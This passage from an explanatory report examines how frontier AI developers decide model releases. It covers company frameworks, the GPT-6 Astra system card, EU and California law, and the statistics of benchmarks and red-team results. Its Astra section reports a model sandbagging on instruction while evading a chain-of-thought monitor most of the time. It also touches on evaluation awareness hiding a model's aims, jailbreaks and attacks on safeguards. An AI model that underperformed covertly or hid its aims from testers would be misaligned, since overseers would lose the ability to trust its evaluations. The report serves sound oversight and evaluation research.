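| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Combining these four judgements supports a stronger conclusion only if they are independent, and they may not be. If a model can hide its aims from an alignment assessment, earlier models may have done the same, which would make Anthropic's good experience with them weaker evidence than it looks. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

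The ratings can also change when a fact behind them turns out to be wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic then revised its February verdict on that risk for the worse. More tests of the model would not have revealed that a safeguard the rating depended on was partly missing.

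### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

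Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework does not give a probability or a required level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the 2025 revision, argues that without a stated level of assurance the framework commits OpenAI to little.

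OpenAI can also change its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may do this only if overall risk does not increase. The condition does not specify how OpenAI would measure overall risk. Like Anthropic's marginal-risk argument, this policy makes the standard for one company's model depend partly on what other companies do.

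### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds for its early-warning evaluations below these levels so that it has time to respond. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff prepare a response plan.

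If the model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff must write a safety case. General release can go ahead only after a corporate governance body has judged the case adequate for each level reached. The framework does not specify how much evidence makes a case adequate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capability and alignment evaluations, state of safeguards | Capability tests, expert assessments, safeguard tests | Early-warning evaluations, safeguard tests |
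| Trigger for stronger safeguards | Capability and usage thresholds | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Who advises | Internal experts, sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Standard for release | Benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | An adequate safety case |
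| Formula for combining evidence | None | None | None |

### When the evidence is inconclusive

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy then sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and earlier models had used ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3, which added classifiers to block help with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

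Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model with unclear results did not meet the first condition, because nobody had shown that it was far enough away, so the company had to treat it as if it had passed the threshold.

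When evidence is inconclusive, this default rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the lighter safeguards. It made sense to add the safeguards to Opus 4 before the tests were conclusive, because releasing a dangerous model under ASL-2 could have contributed to a mass-casualty attack. That would be much worse than spending some money and annoying some biologists with needless refusals if the model was harmless.

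The rule is easy to follow only when the stronger safeguards are ready. If a company can't rule out a danger that it has no way to control, then by the same reasoning it should delay release, which is a much greater sacrifice than adding safeguards.

Anthropic used a similar approach for automated research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Uncertainty about Opus 4 had instead led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards.

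By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because, it said, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

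### A complete decision: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the same default in 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had shown that Astra did have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI released the model with restrictions two days later.

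OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence. The main results, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for comparison, were these:

| Evidence source | Result for Astra | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Above the threshold on three | High in biology |
| Four tests of biological design | Below the threshold on all four | Not Critical in biology |
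| Benchmarks for exploiting software flaws | 100% on ExploitBench, possibly inflated | Supports Critical in cyber |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system, supervised by experts | Working exploits for both | Supports Critical in cyber |
| Outside cyber tests by the security firm Irregular | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for Sol | No separate conclusion |
| Debugging of 41 real research problems | 78% solved | Not High in self-improvement |
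| Attempts by four outside firms to get past the safeguards | No success that met the severity criteria | Supports release |
| Decoy targets that tempt the model to break into other systems | No attempts, against 56% of tests for Sol | Supports release |
| Tests of whether monitors can catch bad behaviour | Worse than Sol | A risk to keep investigating |

The laboratory tests in biology compare the model with experts. For example, Astra scored 56% on a set of 322 virology questions. The threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

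Another result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge correctly, or 63%, which is below the 80% threshold. It refused or avoided another 16. OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper bound on the model's ability, which raised the score to 90%. If Astra had answered those 16 only as well as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI's conclusion on this test therefore does not depend on counting every refusal as correct.

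Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated Astra as High. For the Critical level, none of the four design tests reached its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical. OpenAI does not say in the card what it would have concluded if two of those four tests had reached their thresholds.

The Critical thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests concern biological design, although OpenAI names creative ideation as another important bottleneck. An expert who could already design a pathogen might still benefit from a model's ideas. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra independently, reported that a version trained not to refuse gave an answer that earned full credit on a test of evading DNA-order screening. SecureBio had not seen a full-credit answer before, but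 its reviewers doubted that this one was practical. The card includes this finding but does not explain how it affected the conclusion.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but OpenAI did not rely on that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.

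Experts also gave Astra a browser to attack, without offering it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less alarming because, although Astra broke into real browsers, phones and cloud databases, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to develop exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published successes against hardened targets involve one browser and one operating system, and the card does not define "many". OpenAI gave more weight to the worrying evidence, which is the cautious choice because tests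 can understate what a model can do.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous answers and a monitor that can stop the model when it seems to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI's automated red-teaming found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

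OpenAI also limits who can use the most dangerous skills. Under the ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, compared with 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. The safety of the release therefore depends on vetting as well as on the model. An attacker who takes over a defender's account might get much more help than an ordinary user, and OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considers.

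The monitoring results are the hardest to reconcile with release. OpenAI partly relies on reading Astra's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. When testers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor reading only this text caught Astra less than 11% of the time, though it caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

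Astra's ability to underperform deliberately could affect other parts of the decision. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology and not High in self-improvement because its scores were low enough. Deliberate underperformance would lower the scores in both areas, so both conclusions could be wrong for the same reason. The cyber conclusion is safer, because underperforming could only have made Astra look less dangerous than it is. The testers had told Astra to underperform, so the result doesn't show that it is inclined to do so. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was also more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, but those tests are less convincing too if the model can recognise them.

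Astra scored 0% on an older test of protein design, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because a variable name revealed that each question had only one right answer. That flaw should have made the test easier, and the card's account of it doesn't explain the drop. The cause may be harmless, such as a change in how the model formats its answers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a longer, confidential version of the safeguards report, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. The public card does not disclose what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed, or how much the loss of monitorability counted against the gains in alignment. Outsiders can follow the reasoning up to the capability ratings, but they have to trust leadership's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

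### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and signing the EU Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each such model. In it, the developer has to:

- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding;
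- explain how it made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed.

The second item is especially useful for judging a decision later. For Astra, such a condition might be the discovery of a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request. The AI Office could then hold the developer to its own statement.

The Code lets the developer choose how to combine evidence, much as the EU's vehicle rules leave the final judgement to the authority. But a developer can release an AI model without the AI Office's agreement, while a vehicle needs approval before it goes on the road. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models after release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

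California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The framework must explain how the developer reviews these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The law does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

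A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is harder to enforce than a promise to stop at a stated test score.

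OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit both sets of rules. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, which includes some practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the software company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practice of any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

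They would gain least on the part that matters most for combining evidence:

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it will measure whether it has stayed within that limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Governance has better examples to follow. Anthropic, for instance, scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero.

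The grades measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with a vague framework might still make careful decisions. The grades also cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% does not apply to the current version.

Anthropic now argues that specific lists of controls for future models are too rigid, and that it is better to state what a developer's argument must establish. This is reasonable while tests stop being useful within months. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

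## Setting the decision rule before the results arrive

OpenAI did not say how it would have handled mixed results on Astra's biological design tests. A company with a written decision rule settles such questions before it runs the tests. It has to decide what it is claiming, what it is comparing the model with, how much risk it will accept, how it will combine the results, and what it will do if the evidence is inconclusive.

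### The claim

"The model is safe" is too vague to test. The company with the water-utility problem might instead test the claim that this version of the model will give usable help with an attack on infrastructure in at most one conversation in ten million over the next 90 days. The claim would assume that the company serves only vetted customers, caps conversations and keeps a misuse filter switched on. If the company later removes the cap or connects the model to new tools, it needs new evidence.

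The number of users matters as much as the rate. If customers hold a billion conversations in those 90 days, a rate of one in ten million allows 100 harmful conversations. A company that could tolerate only one would need a much lower rate or far fewer customers. Kaur adds that a measured harm rate depends on the attack method and the scoring rule as well as the model, so the company should also set those in advance.

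### The comparator

Human performance is a good baseline when people already do the same job. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, pairs robotaxis with taxis and automated shuttles with buses for comparison. It warns that statistics on fatal crashes are an especially biased guide to careful driving.

A developer can also compare a new model with its previous one, which is easy because the developer can run the same tests on both. But if each release is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) without any of them failing the comparison.

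The third comparator is no release. Arguments from marginal risk use this comparison, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure than total risk. However, "no release" could mean a world without modern AI or today's world, which includes every rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If the baseline is today's world, every company can point to the others' models to justify its own release, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that overall risk from AI could then grow exponentially.

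Blocking a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download would sacrifice its benefits and prevent no harm. A company can take this into account and still keep a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and limit the total increase in risk since then. Some risks have no baseline, however. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI, so a company needs an absolute limit for them.

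### The acceptable risk

Older industries state such limits as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The EU has also suggested a limit on deaths per hour for driverless vehicles.

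AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, but the probability of a harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what other obstacles they face.

The pass mark for the tests should be stricter than the limit itself. Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, users may get around the safeguards, and engineers may make the model more capable after the assessment. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for these reasons, but Ziosi and colleagues say developers often leave it out.

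### If the evidence is inconclusive

A single threshold forces a yes or no even when the data can't support either answer. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for businesses that use generative AI, sets two thresholds for each measure. A result that meets the stricter one allows use without extra controls, and a result that misses the looser one rules out use. A result in between allows restricted use, with a commitment to reach the stricter threshold by a set date. If the margin of error covers both thresholds, the assessors collect more data before giving a verdict.

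Suppose a company is testing for a minor harm, such as insulting answers, and will accept a rate of 1% with restrictions or 0.1% without them. After 200 prompts with no insulting answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. The true rate could still be above or below either threshold, so the company keeps testing. After 520 prompts with no insulting answers, the bound is about 0.6%, which is low enough for a restricted release. An unrestricted release would require about 3,000 such prompts.

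More testing doesn't always help. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A decision rule therefore needs a deadline for further testing and a default for when it passes. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's default was to apply its stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

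The decision rule should also include a default for tests that nobody ran. If a missing result counted as neutral, a company could benefit from skipping a test it expected to fail. Under *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, missing evidence can lead to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to approval.

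### Gates, weighted scores and panels

Suppose assessors grade four sources out of 100 for how well each supports the safety claim. One company uses gates and requires at least 60 from every source. Another uses a weighted score, with equal weights, and requires an average of at least 70. With invented grades for two models, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 95 | 66 |
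| Red-teaming | 30 | 62 |
| Interpretability | 85 | 64 |
| Developer audit | 90 | 68 |
| **Gates (at least 60 on each)** | Fail | Pass |
| **Weighted score (average of at least 70)** | 75, pass | 65, fail |

Model A has one terrible result and three good ones, while Model B is mediocre throughout. A panel of experts might approve or reject either model. It might approve A if the red team's attack looked easy to block, or reject B if nobody could explain its mediocre results.

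Gates suit the most severe harms, but a long list of them also blocks acceptable models. An acceptable model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent gates has only a 60% chance of passing them all. A company can also game a gate by choosing an easy test or by trying repeatedly. If a risky model has a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the company to report every one.

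**Weighted scores** suit harms of similar kind and size, where it is reasonable to accept slightly more of one for much less of another. They also help in choosing between versions of a model that have all passed the gates. They handle rare disasters poorly. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up a vehicle's remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because those risks generally arise in unusual conditions. A company can also game a score by choosing favorable weights or adding easy tests. For example, a fifth test on which Model B scored 95 would raise its average to 71, enough to pass.

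*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that high scores offset a low one less. Model A's geometric mean is 68, so it fails. But with a red-teaming score of 40 instead of 30, it would get 73 and pass. The paper therefore adds rules that can block release regardless of the score.

**Panels** suit evidence that nobody anticipated, such as Astra's attack on a different flaw from the one its testers had given it. They are the easiest of the three to influence quietly. Management can appoint agreeable members, give them a selective summary or schedule the meeting for the day before launch. It helps if members write down their own estimates before the discussion and record any dissent. Organisers can also test whether reviewers are reading critically. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers sent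 a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning.

A company can combine these methods. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a paper on releasing AI agents, describes a rule that accepts a release only if it passes every gate and its quality score reaches a threshold. A panel could then review the releases that pass and restrict or refuse them. It could not overrule a failed gate, so management would gain little by filling it with friendly members. However, a faulty gate would hold back a good model until someone fixed the test and ran it again.

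### A threshold from costs

A company can derive a pass mark from the costs of its two possible mistakes, releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable and delaying one whose risk is acceptable. Let a needless delay cost 1 unit and a wrong release cost *L* units. If *p* is the probability that the risk is unacceptable, releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and delaying has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Releasing is no worse than delaying when *p* × *L* ≤ 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

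*p* / (1 − *p*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side is the odds of unacceptable risk, so the company should release only if those odds are at most 1/*L*. The odds after testing are the prior odds *O* times the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which means that the evidence must supply

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*).

Suppose a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the company starts from even odds, so *L* = 100 and *O* = 1. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or lower, meaning the results are at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one. The remaining probability of unacceptable risk would be at most 1/101, or just under 1%.

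Kaur derives this threshold and calculates how many clean prompts a company would need to reach it. If an unacceptable model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable model does so half as often, the company needs 915. If the unacceptable rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is still half that, it needs 92,097.

The company with the water-utility problem started from odds of 0.25, so with *L* = 100 it would need a combined ratio of 0.04 or lower to release. Its three results gave a combined ratio of 5.76, which raised the odds to 1.44. At those odds, the formula supports release only if a needless delay would do more harm than a wrong release.

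### Are L and O just guesses?

Anyone calculating a threshold has to guess how much harm a wrong release would do and the prior odds that a new model is dangerous. A precise threshold based on those guesses could look more rigorous than it is, and a company that wanted to launch could choose guesses that allowed it.

The usual reply is that every decision already implies a judgment about how bad a wrong release is compared with a needless delay. A company that releases a model while believing there is a 5% chance that the risk is unacceptable is acting as if a wrong release is at most 19 times as bad as a needless delay (0.95 / 0.05). If the danger is a biological weapon, most people would consider 19 far too low, but they can object to the number only if somebody works it out.

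This is a good reason to write the values down, but it doesn't make them accurate. A company can address some of the uncertainty by trying a range of values. If *L* could be anywhere from 30 to 300 and *O* from 0.25 to 1, the required likelihood ratio lies between 0.13 and 0.003. Evidence with a ratio of 0.5 is too weak under every combination, and evidence with a ratio of 0.002 is strong enough under all of them. The decision depends on the guesses only if the evidence has a ratio between 0.003 and 0.13. Climate and disaster planners use a similar approach called robust decision making, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as testing each option against many plausible futures.

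Deciding whose losses to count is harder. The company bears most of the losses from a delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a wrong release, so an *L* based on the company's own accounts would be far too low. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. If *L* is a million, then starting from even odds, the evidence needs a ratio of one in a million, which no realistic set of tests is likely to provide. For harms on that scale, a gate is more practical than an estimate of *L*. The formula also leaves out restricted release, which may be better than a full release or a delay.

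### Changing the rule after seeing the results

A company whose model scores 68 against a pass mark of 70 will find reasons why 65 would have been more sensible, and some may be good. But nobody, including the company, can tell whether it would have accepted the same reasons if the model had scored 72. Kaur therefore recommends preregistration, which means publicly recording the harm categories, the harm rates the tests should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before making the decision. *EnterpriseVal* has the business owner, the model's owner and a separate risk team agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results.

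Anthropic has published a log of its policy changes, some of which came at awkward times. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic had to guard against, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. The timing left outsiders unable to tell whether the company had met the old standard, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have missed it.

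Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. The new threshold looks harder to reach, though Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

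Some changes to a preset rule are improvements. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed finishing a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushed testers do worse work, is sensible, although relaxing a deadline just after missing it invites suspicion. Anthropic also found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected, and keeping a threshold that nobody can interpret would do little for safety.

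A company can correct its rule without making the current model's test easier by applying stricter requirements immediately, delaying looser ones until the next model, and publishing the current model's result under both versions. It can also have somebody else apply the rule. In *Beyond Object Validation*, a separate program recalculates the decision from the original evidence without using the proposing program's scoring code, and the release fails if the two results differ.

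## Weighing evaluations and red-team results

A decision rule can specify how strong the evidence must be, but the company still has to work out how strong each result is. The likelihood ratio of 0.8 for the example company's clean benchmark result was invented. Kaur shows how to calculate this ratio from the size of the test and the harm rates the company wants to tell apart.

### What a clean result is worth

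Suppose an unacceptable model gives harmful answers to a fraction *u* of prompts, and an acceptable model to a smaller fraction *a*. The chance of a harmless answer to one prompt is 1 − *u* for the first model and 1 − *a* for the second. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio of *n* harmless answers in a row is

[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *a*)]ⁿ.

Kaur sets *a* at half of *u*, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. For 520 prompts, the ratio is

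(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.073 if *u* is 1%, and

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77 if *u* is 0.1%.

A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing none would be surprising. A model with a 0.1% rate would average about 0.5 harmful answers over the whole benchmark and would give none 59% of the time.

Even if an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 520 harmless answers would be only weak evidence against a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio would be 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 0.59.

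Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the test's evidential ceiling. The most reassuring result a benchmark can produce is no harmful answers at all, so a company can calculate how much reassurance is possible before it runs the test. No later reanalysis of the same scores can raise the ceiling. Kaur's figures, converted from bits into changes in the odds, are:

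| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odds ÷ 14 | Odds ÷ 6.8 | 458 |
| 0.1% | Odds ÷ 1.3 | Odds × 1.5 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | Odds ÷ 1.03 | Odds × 1.95 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | Odds ÷ 1.003 | Odds × 1.99 | 460,514 |

If a company can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model has an unacceptable rate of dangerous answers when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms that rare and rely on other evidence. Flagging borderline answers as well can help because it produces a higher rate to measure. But the result is then about borderline answers, and the rate of truly dangerous ones may not change with it.

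It takes more prompts to show that one model is safer than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

Researchers are also looking for ways to measure rare harms without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model answers harmfully one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's harm rate is about one in 100,000. Finding that rate by sampling the original model directly would take hundreds of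 thousands of samples. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and estimates the rate only for the queries that testers choose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a forecasting method that instead uses results from a small test to predict how risk will grow as the number of queries increases.

### When one failure outweighs a clean benchmark

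When *a* is half of *u*, one harmful answer and a clean result carry equal evidence at a harm rate *u* of about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. With 520 prompts, that rate is about 0.133%, or one in 750. The harmful answer changes the odds more than the clean result does at lower rates, and less at higher ones. Making the benchmark ten times as large lowers the rate at which they are equal by a factor of ten.

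At twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%, a single harmful answer is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favours the acceptable model. At a rate of 1%, for example, an unacceptable model would be expected to give 5.2 harmful answers and an acceptable one 2.6, and one is closer to 2.6. No harmful answers would favour the acceptable model more strongly.

These figures concern how often a model causes harm. If the company wants to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a reproduced failure is much stronger evidence. Suppose a test reports a failure in almost all models that have the capability and in 5% of models that lack it. By Kaur's formula, a reported failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 1/0.05, or 20. If the test detects the capability only half the time, the factor is 10.

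### Why attack success rate misleads

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that produced harmful behaviour. A rate of 90% could mean that the model is unusually weak, or that this red team can break almost any model. To tell these apart, the company needs to know how often the same red team succeeds against unacceptable models and how often against acceptable ones. The formula for clean prompts also works for red-team campaigns, with *u* and *a* as those two success rates. Kaur's illustrative figures give these likelihood ratios:

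| Success against unacceptable models | Success against acceptable models | Ratio if a campaign fails | Ratio if a campaign succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |

Both red teams have the same success rate against unacceptable models. But one failed campaign by the first team lowers the odds of unacceptable risk by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. Five failed campaigns by the second team lower the odds by only a factor of 7.6. A success by the second team barely changes the odds, although the company still has to fix the weakness.

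Success rates from different exercises are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) re-examines a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if real attackers can keep trying, but both methods should get the same number of attempts.

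The judge that scores the answers can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer harmfully half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could give harmful-answer rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. Some prompts labeled harmful are actually harmless. One published set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model that answered it helpfully counted as unsafe.

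A red team's findings also depend on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the area of risk named in the instructions shifted the results about as much as changing the model. If a red team told to look for privacy violations reports no cases of the model helping with cyberattacks, that is weak evidence that the model won't help with them.

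### Positive controls

To find out whether a red team breaks unacceptable models 90% of the time, the company needs to test the team on a model it knows is unacceptable. A positive control is a system known to have the dangerous property, used to check that a test can detect it. The company could train a copy of its model to give instructions for attacking infrastructure, then give the copy to red teams without telling them what it is.

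If nine out of ten independent campaigns found the problem, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, but with so few campaigns the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The company would also need the red team's success rate against acceptable models. This rate is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Where it can't be measured, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which gives a conservative value for a failed campaign.

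In the earlier calculation, the red team's discovery had a likelihood ratio of 6 because the company assumed success rates of 60% and 10% without measuring either. If the second rate were 40%, the ratio would be 1.5, and the discovery would have changed the odds much less.

A control can also be too easy to detect. A model that engineers have crudely trained to misbehave may do so in every conversation, while a real dangerous model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. The detection rate for the control would then be higher than the rate for the real model. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

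### Counting the trials

A red-team campaign in which each prompt builds on the last answer counts as one trial. A second trial starts over without any information from the first, using a different person or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. Counting the prompts separately would make a failed campaign of 100 prompts look like 100 independent failures to break the model.

Benchmark prompts reworded from a few templates have a milder version of this problem. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

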